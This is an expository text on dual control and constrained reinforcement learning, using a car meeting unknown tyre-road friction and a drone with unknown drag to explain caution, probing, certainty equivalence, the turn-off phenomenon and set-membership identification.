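# Dual control under constraints: learning changed dynamics without violating safety limits

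## Constrained agents and changed dynamics

Dual control means steering a system while learning how it behaves. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the problem in 1960 and gave it its name. Safety limits make it harder, because the action the agent would learn most from may also break one of them. Engineers face this problem with cars, drones and robots. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, face it whenever they train an agent in one setting and use it in another.

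As a running example, suppose a controller learned to drive a car in simulation on dry asphalt and now meets a road whose grip it does not know. Most of the difference comes from the tyre–road friction coefficient μ, which is the largest horizontal force a tyre can pass to the road divided by the vertical load on the tyre. Braking and cornering share this limited force, so a tyre that brakes hard has less left for turning. *Estimation of Tire-Road Friction for Road Vehicles* (2019) used a value of 0.8 for dry pavement in simulation. Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* that standard onboard sensors do not measure μ, so the car has to infer it from its own motion.

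### Rewards, costs and limits

The usual formal model for an agent with safety limits is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). For the car, a state consists of position, speed and heading, and an action sets the steering, throttle and brake. A transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. A reward $r(s,a)$ measures progress along the road, and a cost $c(s,a)$ measures what the designer wants to limit, which in this case is sliding. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards and costs count for less. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies the constraint.

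What "respect" means depends on how the designer writes the constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common forms, and the rest of this subject needs three of them. The most popular puts a budget $d$ on the expected total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

To satisfy it, a policy must keep its cost within the budget on average over many runs, so several good runs can make up for a bad one. A joint chance constraint caps the probability of any violation during a run:

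$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\,s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t\,\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

A joint chance constraint requires a policy to keep the share of runs that contain even one violation at or below $\varepsilon$. A state-wise constraint requires $c(s_t,a_t)$ to stay under its limit at every step with probability one. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls constraints that apply at every step "hard" and budgets on average cost "expected".

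The choice of constraint affects which controllers count as safe. A controller that slides in one run out of a hundred, for 300 time steps when it does, would have a violation probability of 0.01 and pass a 5 per cent cap. But its expected number of sliding steps would be 3, so it would fail a budget of one step, and it would also fail a state-wise limit. The probability of any violation cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a policy that holds the undiscounted expected count to 0.05 also meets the 5 per cent cap.

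A policy whose expected cost is at most $d - \xi$ satisfies the constraint with a safety margin of $\xi$. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that a single policy has a positive margin in every task the agent might meet. This assumption seems mild for a car on flat roads, as long as driving very slowly is an available policy.

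### The hidden context

A hidden quantity that affects the transition rule, such as friction, is called a context and written $\theta$. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) models such quantities with a constrained hidden-parameter process, a CMDP whose transitions depend on a parameter such as friction or gravity. The model includes the set of values the parameter can take and a prior distribution over them. The agent cannot observe the parameter and has to infer it from the transitions it experiences. A context stays fixed or changes slowly. For example, a vehicle may carry the same payload for a whole trip or drive on the same road surface for some kilometres.

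The next state depends on the context and on noise:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t,\theta) + w_t.$$

Here $w_t$ is a fresh random disturbance at every step, such as a gust of wind or a bump. Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a model of this kind and separate the agent's belief about the parameters from the noise. Data can remove uncertainty about $\theta$, which is epistemic, but not uncertainty about $w_t$, which is aleatoric. A hundred braking manoeuvres on one surface can give a close estimate of $\theta$, because $\theta$ is the same in all of them, but they do not help predict the next gust. A safe controller therefore always needs some margin for noise, while the margin it keeps for an unknown context is in principle temporary.

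An agent can record what it knows about $\theta$ as a context set or a belief. A context set $\Theta$ contains the values of $\theta$ that the data have not yet ruled out. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) start with a friction interval of 0.45 to 1.05 for a simulated race car and narrow it as measurements come in. A belief $b(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over contexts, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies the old probability of each context by the probability of the observed transition under that context, then rescales so that the total is one.

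A context set and a belief support different safety guarantees. With a context set, "safe" can mean safe for every $\theta$ in the set and every disturbance within a known bound, but this guarantee fails if the true context was never in the set. With a belief, "safe" usually means that the probability of a violation, over both $\theta$ and the noise, stays under $\varepsilon$. This guarantee is only as good as the prior.

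### How a safe policy becomes unsafe

A car rounding a flat bend of radius $R$ at speed $v$ needs a sideways force equal to $v^2/(gR)$ times its weight, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration. It can hold the bend only if $v^2/(gR) \le \mu$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between the tyres and the road. For a radius of 50 metres and a dry road with $\mu$ at 0.8, the limit is about 71 km/h. A controller that learned there might settle on 67 km/h, which requires a friction coefficient of about 0.7 and leaves a reasonable margin. On a road with $\mu$ at 0.45, the limit drops to about 53 km/h, so the car slides off the bend if the controller still drives at 67 km/h.

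The policy and the constraint stayed the same, but whether a policy satisfies its constraint also depends on the dynamics, and training checked this only on dry road. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) called this problem constrained model misspecification and noted that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet investigated how misspecification affects an agent's ability to satisfy constraints.

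For the expected-cost constraint there is a bound on how much can go wrong. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, study policies that learn in a simulator and then run on a real robot with no further training. In simplified notation, their result is

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big].$$

$D(s,a)$ is the distance between the simulated and the real distribution of the next state, averaged over the situations the policy visits in simulation, and $L$ measures how steeply future cost changes with the state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ equals 99, so a small error at each step can add up to a large excess over the budget. The bound limits how large a violation could be and gives the slack a policy needs in simulation to be sure of avoiding one, but it does not imply that a violation will occur.

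In a companion result, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the probability of a violation by $\alpha + L\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the violation probability under the old context, $\delta$ is the size of the shift and $L$ is the sensitivity of safety to context. The proof, which the paper only sketches, assumes that the dynamics and the cost vary smoothly with context. Friction fits that assumption poorly, because the 67 km/h controller is safe at every μ from 0.8 down to about 0.7 but slides just below that. Only a very large $L$ covers such a sudden change, and the bound then gives little information about moderate shifts.

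Training on many contexts does not ensure that an agent meets its cost budget in each one. Robotics researchers commonly use domain randomisation, which trains an agent across simulations with different parameters. In its plain form, the agent only has to meet the budget on average across those simulations. If the budget is 1, a policy that incurs no cost on nine roads and a cost of 8 on a tenth, icy road passes with an average of 0.8, even though its cost on the icy road is eight times the budget. As and colleagues name this averaging as one reason why simulated costs can understate real ones, and they observed such failures in their own experiments.

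### Four responses

Suppose the controller now has reason to doubt that the road is dry, and knows only that μ lies somewhere between 0.45 and 1.05.

The car can ignore the change and keep driving at 67 km/h. This is certainty equivalence, which means acting as if a best estimate were exact, and here the estimate is also out of date. If every value in the interval is equally likely, the car's chance of sliding is about 5 in 12.

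A constrained agent can be pessimistic, choosing actions that satisfy the constraints in every context it still considers possible or, in softer versions, on average over the worst share of them. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) formulate the strict version as finding the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that satisfy the constraint under every transition rule in a set. On the bend, a pessimistic car drives at 53 km/h. This is safe in every road condition it considers possible, but if μ is really 1.05, it is about a third slower than the 82 km/h the car could have driven.

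The agent can learn passively, updating its belief or context set from the data the task produces. This requires no extra exploration, but the agent does not control how informative the data are.

An agent can also probe (active learning), choosing an action partly for what it will reveal. Racing drivers do this by habit. In interviews for *Accelerating Autonomy* (2024), they described making increasingly strong inputs and comparing the car's response with its usual stable behaviour until they found the limit. A road car can do something similar less conspicuously. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) presents a controller that distributes torque among the wheels to work the tyres harder and find the peak friction, while still following the driver's input.

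Pessimism combines with either kind of learning. The controller stays safe across the current context set and speeds up as the set shrinks.

### Why the useful data can be dangerous

The pessimistic controller takes the bend at 53 km/h, which requires a friction coefficient of 0.45, and the tyres hold. This shows only that μ is at least 0.45, which the controller already assumed. If tyres gripped perfectly up to their limit and then let go, the car could drive this way for years without narrowing its context set. To find out whether μ exceeds 0.50, it would have to take the bend at about 56 km/h, which requires 0.50. If every value in the interval is equally likely, there is a one in twelve chance that the tyres would slide. Collecting the data that would let the car drive both safely and fast may therefore be dangerous.

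Real tyres slip slightly before they reach the limit, and that slip carries some information about friction, though it is weak. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, observes that the available friction can generally be seen only at the limits of grip, and that estimates from gentle driving tend to be noisy. They can also be too high or too low. In *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025), a tyre model fitted to simulated data with no more than 2 per cent slip greatly overestimated the peak force, which is the dangerous kind of error. Both methods in the 2019 simulation study *Estimation of Tire-Road Friction for Road Vehicles* underestimated friction until the tyres came near their peak. They also needed a minimum slip angle before they could start, and in one manoeuvre the car did not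 reach it for twelve seconds, during which the estimate stayed at its initial guess of 0.5.

Naveed and colleagues had a simulated race car lap a circuit under a 5 per cent failure tolerance. With the friction interval fixed at its initial width, a lap took 244.85 seconds. Passive learning cut that to 77.10 seconds, and probing to 76.40. Nearly all of the gain came from passive learning, presumably because racing, unlike ordinary driving, works the tyres hard even without probing.

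The probes were also risky. In separate tests, Naveed and colleagues set the true friction to 0.45, the bottom of the interval. Probes that had passed the safety check at tolerances of 5 and 10 per cent then broke the tyre-force limit, while the controller with a 1 per cent tolerance stayed within it throughout the eight-second test.

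## Feldbaum's dual control: caution, probing and the dual effect

Feldbaum's original problem was to find the controller with the lowest expected total cost for a system whose behaviour is not fully known, and it included no safety limits. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) compared basic problems of communication theory with those of automatic control and set out the problem of designing a statistically optimal dual controller. Feldbaum left the solution and examples to parts II to IV, which ran into 1961. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) described dual control as a combination of trial actions, which produce knowledge about the system, and directive actions, which bring it to the required state.

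In practice, one action usually both controls the system and helps the controller learn about it. The difficult part is deciding how much control to give up to learn more.

### Planning over the information state

Dynamic programming finds an optimal controller by working backwards from the last decision, choosing each one on the assumption that all later decisions will be optimal. If the dynamics are known, the controller can base each decision on the physical state alone, but otherwise it must also take history into account. For example, two identical cars approaching the same bend at the same speed should take it differently if one has a precise estimate of the friction coefficient μ from ten hard stops and the other has only a range of 0.45 to 1.05.

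The planner therefore works with the information state, which adds the belief to the physical state. Bar-Shalom (1985), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, defines it as whatever summarises the past well enough to predict the future probabilistically. A belief over the state and the unknown parameters is sufficient if the noise is independent from step to step. If gusts were correlated over time, recent ones would help predict the next, and the belief would have to cover them too.

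Control engineers write $x$ for the state and $u$ for the action, which they call the input, and they minimise cost instead of maximising reward. With $I_t$ for the information state, the Bellman equation is

$$V_t(I_t)=\min_{u_t}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,c(x_t,u_t)+V_{t+1}(I_{t+1})\;\big|\;I_t,u_t\,\big].$$

$V_t$ is the lowest expected cost from step $t$ to the end, and the expectation covers both the noise and the unknown context. The term $c(x_t,u_t)$ is the immediate cost. Learning cannot lower it, because the controller pays it before the next measurement arrives. $V_{t+1}(I_{t+1})$ is the cost of everything afterwards. Its argument contains the next physical state, which the input steers, and the next belief, which the input can sharpen or leave vague. The value of information enters only through that belief. The equation needs no separate bonus for exploring, because a better-informed controller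 has lower costs later and that saving is already in $V_{t+1}$. (Bayes-adaptive problems with a cost budget extend the equation to safety limits.)

The minimisation at step $t+1$ sits inside the expectation at step $t$, so the plan allows for later inputs that will depend on measurements not yet taken. In Bar-Shalom's words, the optimal controller uses "what it knows about what it shall know". Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, used this to distinguish feedback controllers from closed-loop ones. A feedback controller responds to each measurement but plans without regard to future ones, so any learning is accidental. A closed-loop controller also plans with the statistics of future measurements, and only this kind can probe deliberately.

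Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, isolate the information part in about the simplest model that has one. An input $u$ produces a measurement $y=\theta u+e$, where the noise $e$ has variance 1, and nothing carries over to the next step except the belief. The belief is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $P$. An input reduces the variance by

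$$\eta=\frac{P^2u^2}{1+Pu^2},$$

and it shifts the mean by a random amount whose variance is also $\eta$. For any function $J(m,P)$ that gives the future cost, the change in expected future cost due to learning is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[J(m+\sqrt{\eta}\,w,\;P-\eta)\big]-J(m,P),$$

with $w$ a standard normal variable. A negative $\Delta$ means that the information is worth having. For small $\eta$,

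$$\Delta\approx-\eta\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial P}-\frac12\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial m^2}\right).$$

The first derivative measures how much uncertainty increases $J$, and the second derivative accounts for changes in the estimate as data arrive. For example, if $J=m^2+\lambda P$, then $\Delta=(1-\lambda)\eta$, so information helps when $\lambda$ exceeds 1 and makes no difference when $\lambda$ equals 1.

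Wang and colleagues prove, under mild smoothness conditions, that information is worthless at every belief exactly when $J$ equals the cost under full knowledge of $\theta$, averaged over the belief. In that case, not knowing $\theta$ does not increase the cost. Information can also be worthless at only some beliefs. For example, with $J=\max(P-\gamma,0)$, a controller gains nothing from learning once the variance $P$ is below $\gamma$, because its estimate is already good enough.

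The case $\lambda<1$, where information seems to do harm, deserves some suspicion. The exact optimal cost-to-go never behaves this way, because a controller can ignore a measurement. But nearly every practical controller uses an approximate cost-to-go, and a poor approximation could make it avoid informative actions needlessly.

### Certainty equivalence and the dual effect

Certainty equivalence, the policy of the car that kept driving at 67 km/h, is common and takes little computation. It is optimal in one important class of problems, and why it is optimal there explains what goes wrong in other problems.

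Take $x'=ax+bu+w$ with $a$ and $b$ known, a noisy sensor for $x$, and a cost that is quadratic in the state and the input. Suppose $a=1$ and the controller estimates $x$ at 3.0 when the true value is 3.4. An input that moves the state by $-3$ takes the estimate to 0 and the true value to 0.4, before noise. The error is still 0.4, as it would be for any other input. The expected square of the state is the square of the estimate plus the error variance. No input can change the variance, so the controller can ignore it and minimise the first term, and probing has no benefit. Tse shows that the cost-to-go in this case is a quadratic function of the estimate plus terms in the future error variances, which an engineer can compute before the run begins.

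In the 1970s Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse turned this into a general condition, which Corva (2026) restates in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. An input has a second-order dual effect if the covariance of the estimation error, given all the data, depends on past inputs. Bar-Shalom calls a control without this effect neutral.

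An unknown input gain produces a dual effect. If $b$ is uncertain with mean $m$, the next state contains an unpredictable part $(b-m)u$, which grows with the input. A large input therefore makes the next state harder to predict, which is a reason for caution, but it also reveals more about $b$, which is a reason to probe. When $u=0$, the controller learns nothing about $b$.

Some hidden quantities can be learned equally well whatever the input. Suppose the controller knows the gain but not the constant headwind $d$ in $x'=x+u+d+w$. Subtracting the known $x$ and $u$ from $x'$ leaves $d+w$, which does not depend on the input, so the controller has no reason to change its behaviour to learn this context.

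A dual effect can also arise when every parameter is known. Corva gives a scalar example with a sensor whose noise variance is $1+x^2$, so it is most accurate near zero. Moving the predicted state to 2 instead of 0 raises the noise variance from 1 to 5 and cuts the information in the next reading from about 0.55 nats to 0.17 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With constant noise, both moves would give the same amount of information.

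According to Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem, certainty equivalence is optimal for linear dynamics and quadratic cost if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order. The "if" direction still holds, but Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found an error in the "only if" direction and gave a counterexample in which a certainty-equivalent controller is optimal even though the control affects the error covariance. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a single step of the Bellman equation. In their model the input always affects the variance, yet the certainty-equivalent input is still optimal whenever the expected future cost does not depend on the input. So a dual effect does not show that probing is worthwhile, though its absence is a good reason not to probe.

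### The cautious law and turn-off

The smallest example with an unknown gain is

$$x'=x+bu+w,$$

where $w$ has variance 1, the controller observes $x$ exactly, and the cost of a step is $x'^2$. The letter $b$ here is the usual control symbol for the gain, so it plays the part of the context $\theta$ and does not stand for a belief. The controller believes that $b$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Since $\mathbb{E}[b^2]=m^2+s^2$, the expected cost is

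$$\mathbb{E}[x'^2]=(x+mu)^2+s^2u^2+1.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives the cautious law

$$u=-\frac{x\,m}{m^2+s^2}.$$

The certainty-equivalent law drops the $s^2u^2$ term and gives $u=-x/m$. The two laws agree when $s^2=0$, and the cautious input shrinks towards zero as the uncertainty grows.

The new variance of $b$ after one observation is $s^2/(1+s^2u^2)$. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) derives a version of this for general noise variance. Now suppose $x=1$, $m=1$ and $s^2=9$. This belief is so wide that $b$ has a 37 per cent chance of being negative, in which case the input pushes $x$ the wrong way. The table compares four choices of first input. The last column assumes that the controller uses the cautious law in a second and final step, where that law is optimal because no steps follow.

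| First input | Expected cost of first step | Variance of $b$ afterwards | Expected cost of two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 2.00 | 9.00 | 4.80 |
| −0.10 (cautious) | 1.90 | 8.26 | 4.66 |
| −0.21 (best over two steps) | 2.02 | 6.44 | 4.52 |
| −1.00 (certainty-equivalent) | 10.00 | 0.90 | about 12 |

Certainty equivalence yields a lot of information, but its control loss is far too high. The cautious law is best for one step, but it barely improves on doing nothing and leaves the variance close to its initial value. The best first input over two steps, found by numerical integration, is about twice the cautious one. That first step alone is slightly worse than doing nothing, but the controller makes up for this in the second step. This is probing in Feldbaum's sense. The improvement is small here, about 3 per cent of the total loss, because there is only one later step in which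 to use the knowledge.

Caution becomes a more serious problem when the gain drifts. Suppose $b$ changes at random between steps, with a variance of 1 per step. The cautious input reduces the variance to 8.26, but drift raises it to 9.26, which is more than the controller started with. At the same $x$ and $m$, the next cautious input is about −0.097 instead of −0.1. The smaller input reveals less about $b$, so the uncertainty keeps growing and the input shrinks toward zero.

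Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. Wittenmark (1971) wrote a report on it at the Lund Institute of Technology, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture course at the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2025) teaches that turn-off usually happens when the gain or the control signal is small. Ritschel therefore recommends the cautious controller for constant or nearly constant parameters but not, in general, for time-varying systems.

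In the example, turn-off lasts longest when the estimated gain is near zero. At $s^2=9$, an observation removes more variance than drift adds only if the input exceeds about 0.118 in magnitude. With $m=1$, the cautious law produces such an input once $|x|$ exceeds about 1.2, which noise soon causes. With $m=0.1$, $|x|$ must first exceed about 10.6.

The input rarely stays near zero forever in a system like this one. While it does, noise accumulates in $x$, and the cautious input grows in proportion to $x$. Eventually the input is large enough to be informative, the estimate of $b$ jumps, and the control returns abruptly. A controller that behaves this way might have a tolerable average cost and still break a state-wise limit while $x$ is large.

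Bursts also have other causes. In *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström points out that parameter updates feed sensor noise into an adaptive controller's coefficients, so the whole loop behaves like a linear system with random coefficients. His simplest example, a first-order system of this kind, shows irregular bursts. Bursts in a log are therefore weak evidence of turn-off unless the input faded first.

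The benefit of dual control seems to depend on whether the parameters drift. Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985), in *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, compared a cautious and a dual controller on a simplified model of helicopter vibration with constant unknown parameters. In a 1984 paper that Bar-Shalom reprints, the same three researchers judged that dual control is only slightly better than caution for most practical steady-state problems with constant parameters, but sometimes significantly better when the parameters vary at random. They also reported that an earlier, simpler dual controller lowered the average cost but was unacceptable in many cases, because it did not account for how sensitive the future cost was to errors in the parameter estimates.

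### Why the exact solution is out of reach

Even the two-step problem above has no closed-form solution. Klenske and Hennig explain that the best second input is a ratio of polynomials in the first input, the noise and the unknown $b$, and the planner has to average its square over the noise and $b$. For two steps, they estimated the expected cost by random sampling and found minima on either side of zero, so doing nothing was not optimal. They knew of no successful sampling solution for longer horizons in continuous state spaces.

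Tse describes the general obstacles. The information state may have infinitely many dimensions, or its dimension may grow with time. The optimal cost-to-go usually has no explicit formula, so a computer can only store it as a table, which becomes too large to store along with the best input for each entry.

The scalar example is manageable because its information state consists of three numbers, $x$, $m$ and $s^2$. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (Åström and Helmersson, 1986) studies a system of this type. But one of Tse's test problems has three state variables and six unknown parameters. Even if a Gaussian belief were exact, it would have nine means and 45 variances and covariances. With ten grid points for each of those 54 numbers, the table would have $10^{54}$ entries.

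Posing the problem differently can avoid this. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, treats control as a game in which an opponent picks both the disturbances and the unknown parameters of a linear system. He derives the optimal controller explicitly, and it still balances exploration against exploitation. However, it optimises for the worst case rather than the average, and the result covers only fully actuated systems, in which the inputs can push every state variable directly.

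For the average-case problem, engineers use approximations. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, notes that many of them start from the cautious controller and add some probing, for example by putting a term for the quality of the parameter estimates into the cost. Others set a minimum size for the input, cap the parameter uncertainty, or add a test signal. Ritschel gives an instructive version of the added term, which rewards the controller for shrinking its uncertainty, with a weight $\rho$. For the scalar example it gives

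$$u=-\frac{x\,m}{m^2-\rho s^2}.$$

Setting $\rho=-1$ gives the cautious law, $\rho=0$ gives certainty equivalence, and a positive $\rho$ gives a more forceful input than either. The formula is convenient, but $\rho$ is hard to choose. With $m=1$ and $s^2=9$, the best first input of −0.21 corresponds to $\rho\approx-0.42$, well on the cautious side. Setting $\rho=0.05$ gives an input of −1.8, and at $\rho=1/9$ the formula breaks down because the reward for learning outweighs any penalty on a larger input.

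### Splitting the cost

Tse, Bar-Shalom and Lewis Meier published a more principled approximation in 1973. It keeps the structure of the Bellman equation but replaces the future cost with an estimate that is quick to compute. It reduces the belief to a mean and a covariance over the state and the unknown parameters together. For each candidate input, the algorithm predicts the next state and computes a nominal trajectory from there to the end, using the inputs that would be best without noise or uncertainty. Around that trajectory it approximates the cost by a quadratic function, for which the best later corrections have a known formula. The algorithm searches for the input with the lowest approximate total cost, applies it, takes a measurement and starts again.

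Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, show that the approximate cost of an input splits into three parts, $J=J_D+J_C+J_P$. The deterministic part $J_D$ is the cost of the input and of the nominal trajectory. The caution and probing parts are

$$J_C=\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big[K_{t+1}\Sigma_{t+1|t}\big]+\tfrac12\sum_{j=t+1}^{N-1}\operatorname{tr}\big[K_{j+1}Q_j\big],\qquad J_P=\tfrac12\sum_{j=t+1}^{N-1}\operatorname{tr}\big[A_j\Sigma_{j|j}\big].$$

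For single numbers, the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ of a product is just the product. $\Sigma_{t+1|t}$ is the uncertainty about the next state before the controller measures it, and $Q_j$ is the variance of the process noise. No later measurement can remove these uncertainties in time. $K$ measures how much deviations from the nominal path add to the cost. In the scalar example, caution corresponds to the term $s^2u^2$. $\Sigma_{j|j}$ is the uncertainty that will remain after the measurement at step $j$, when the controller makes its next decision, and $A_j$ measures how much this uncertainty worsens that decision. The weights $A_j$ are never negative, so an input that shrinks future uncertainty can lower $J_P$.

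Bar-Shalom and Tse tested the split on a two-period problem, $x'=0.7x+bu+3.5+w$, with $b$ uncertain around −0.5. As the first input grew, the caution part rose and the probing part fell. The certainty-equivalent first input was 2.53, the split gave 1.33, and the true optimum was 1.63. They found the optimum with 10,000 simulated runs per candidate. In this case caution outweighed probing, and the approximation was somewhat too cautious.

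In six of the seven cases Bar-Shalom and Tse tried, the algorithm with a probing term had a higher average cost than a simple controller that allows for present uncertainty but does not anticipate future measurements. The simple controller came within 5 per cent of the optimum in all six. In the seventh case, the prior mean of $b$ was zero. The simple controller and certainty equivalence both chose an input of zero, as the cautious law does when $m=0$, and had an average cost of 24.10. The algorithm with a probing term chose 2.40 and had an average cost of 18.70, against an optimum of 17.60. They attribute the simple controller's good results to the short horizon and, outside the seventh case, to accidental learning.

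Tse's 1974 experiments used a longer horizon of 20 periods and the system with three state variables and six unknown parameters. The controller had to bring one state variable to a target at the end in the first task, and all three in the second. Over 20 simulated runs of the first task, the average cost was 6 for a controller that knew the parameters, 114 for certainty equivalence and 14 for the dual algorithm. In the second task the figures were 15, 104 and 28. Before the final stage, the dual algorithm used more control effort than certainty equivalence, about 3.2 against 1.4 in the first task and 12 against 7 in the second. Most of the extra effort in the second task came early, when the algorithm still had time to use what it learned.

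Certainty equivalence did better on the harder task than on the easier one because the harder task forced it to act vigorously from about step 12, which happened to reveal the gains. In the easier task it could wait almost until the end to act, and by then it had learned little.

These results are good but incomplete evidence for anticipating future measurements when the horizon is long. Tse compared the dual algorithm only with certainty equivalence, which neither probes nor acts cautiously, so some of the improvement may be due to caution rather than probing. Twenty runs is also a small sample, and the cost of certainty equivalence varied widely, with a standard deviation of 140 in the first task. The dual algorithm took 45 seconds per run on a 1970s mainframe, compared with 6 for certainty equivalence, and Tse thought it best suited to problems with hours or days between decisions.

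## How actions reveal the dynamics

A dual controller has to predict how much a candidate action will teach it about the context. The calculation is simplest when the unknown quantities enter the dynamics linearly, which they often do even when the motion is strongly nonlinear. One of the test cases of Naveed and colleagues is a small drone with an unknown drag coefficient $C_d$. Air drag accelerates it by $-C_d\lVert v\rVert v$, where $v$ is its velocity. This is quadratic in speed but linear in $C_d$. Subtracting the known effects of gravity and thrust from the measured acceleration leaves

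$$z=\varphi\,\theta+e,\qquad |e|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\theta$ is the context $C_d$, and $\varphi=-\lVert v\rVert v$ is the regressor, the known factor that multiplies the unknown. The error $e$ contains gusts and other disturbances, and its size is at most $\varepsilon$. (This $\varepsilon$ is separate from the failure tolerance of a chance constraint.) The regressor depends on the drone's motion, so the controller can choose it. When the drone hovers, the regressor is zero and measurements give no information about drag. Doubling the speed quadruples the regressor's size. With several unknowns, the regressor becomes a matrix $\Phi$ with one column per unknown.

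Because acceleration is hard to compute from noisy data, Naveed and colleagues integrate the equation over short windows. This gives $Y=\mathcal F\theta+W$, where $Y$ depends on the change in state and $\mathcal F$ is the integrated regressor.

### Excitation

A large regressor is not enough to identify several unknowns. Suppose the drone flies in a straight line with unknown drag and an unknown constant push $d$ from the wind. At 1 m/s, every reading gives $d-C_d$, so repeated readings at that speed cannot separate the two. Adding a reading at 2 m/s, which gives $d-4C_d$, determines both.

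Finite excitation is the condition that the data collected so far cover every direction in this way:

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\sum_j \mathcal F_j^\top\mathcal F_j\Big)\ge\lambda_{\text{FE}}>0.$$

The sum measures how strongly the data respond to a change of context in each direction, and its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ measures the response in the weakest direction. $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero for two readings at 1 m/s and about 0.49 for one reading at each speed (treating each reading as one row of $\mathcal F$).

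Persistent excitation requires the same coverage in every time window of some length $T$:

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\int_{t}^{t+T}\mathcal F^\top\mathcal F\;d\tau\Big)\ge c>0\quad\text{at every time } t.$$

An agent can achieve finite excitation with one good manoeuvre, but it has to keep producing informative data for persistent excitation. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) also puts an upper limit on the integral.

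A similar problem arises in estimating the grip of a car's front and rear tyres separately. According to *IMU-Centric Moving Horizon Estimation for Lateral Dynamics Estimation* (2026), sideways acceleration reveals the sum of the forces on the two axles, and the car's rotation reveals their turning effect. An estimator can use these signals to separate front grip from rear grip if both axles slip by a non-negligible amount.

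### Ruling out contexts

Set-membership identification keeps only the contexts that could have produced the data. For one unknown $\theta$ and a positive regressor $\varphi$, a reading $z$ limits $\theta$ to values between $(z-\varepsilon)/\varphi$ and $(z+\varepsilon)/\varphi$. The new context set is the overlap of the old one with this interval. The method never removes the true context as long as the error stays within $\varepsilon$. With several unknowns, Naveed and colleagues use linear programming to find the smallest and largest remaining value of each, and keep the resulting box.

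A planner needs to know how narrow the set will become before it has the reading. Call the true context $\theta^*$, and suppose that another context $\theta$ also survives. The reading is $z=\varphi\theta^*+e$, and survival means $|z-\varphi\theta|\le\varepsilon$. Therefore

$$\varphi\,|\theta-\theta^*|\le|e|+\varepsilon\le2\varepsilon.$$

Every surviving parameter value lies within $2\varepsilon/\varphi$ of the truth on either side, so the set is at most $4\varepsilon/\varphi$ wide. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a regressor of 0.2 gives a bound of 2.0 and a regressor of 1 gives 0.4. Once the reading arrives, the interval is $2\varepsilon/\varphi$ wide. The advance bound is twice that because the interval could extend that far to either side of the truth.

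Naveed and colleagues start with the drone's drag coefficient $C_d$ known only to lie between 0 and 1. With the same $\varepsilon$, flying at 0.45 m/s gives a regressor of magnitude about 0.2 and a bound of 2.0, which is wider than the initial interval and so doesn't guarantee any narrowing. At 3 m/s the bound is 0.04, so drag is easy to learn in any fast flight. In their three simulated scenarios, even a drone that learned only passively narrowed the interval by 98.3 to 99.8 per cent.

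Repeating a reading does not improve the bound on the set's width that can be guaranteed in advance, because the errors might all be the same. The set's actual width after several readings with the same regressor is $(2\varepsilon-r)/\varphi$, where $r$ is the gap between the largest and smallest error. If wind causes the errors, gusts can therefore narrow the set quickly, while a steady wind leaves it as wide as after the first reading.

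With several unknowns, the bound for one of them is

$$4\varepsilon\,\min_\lambda\lVert\lambda\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to } A^\top\lambda=d.$$

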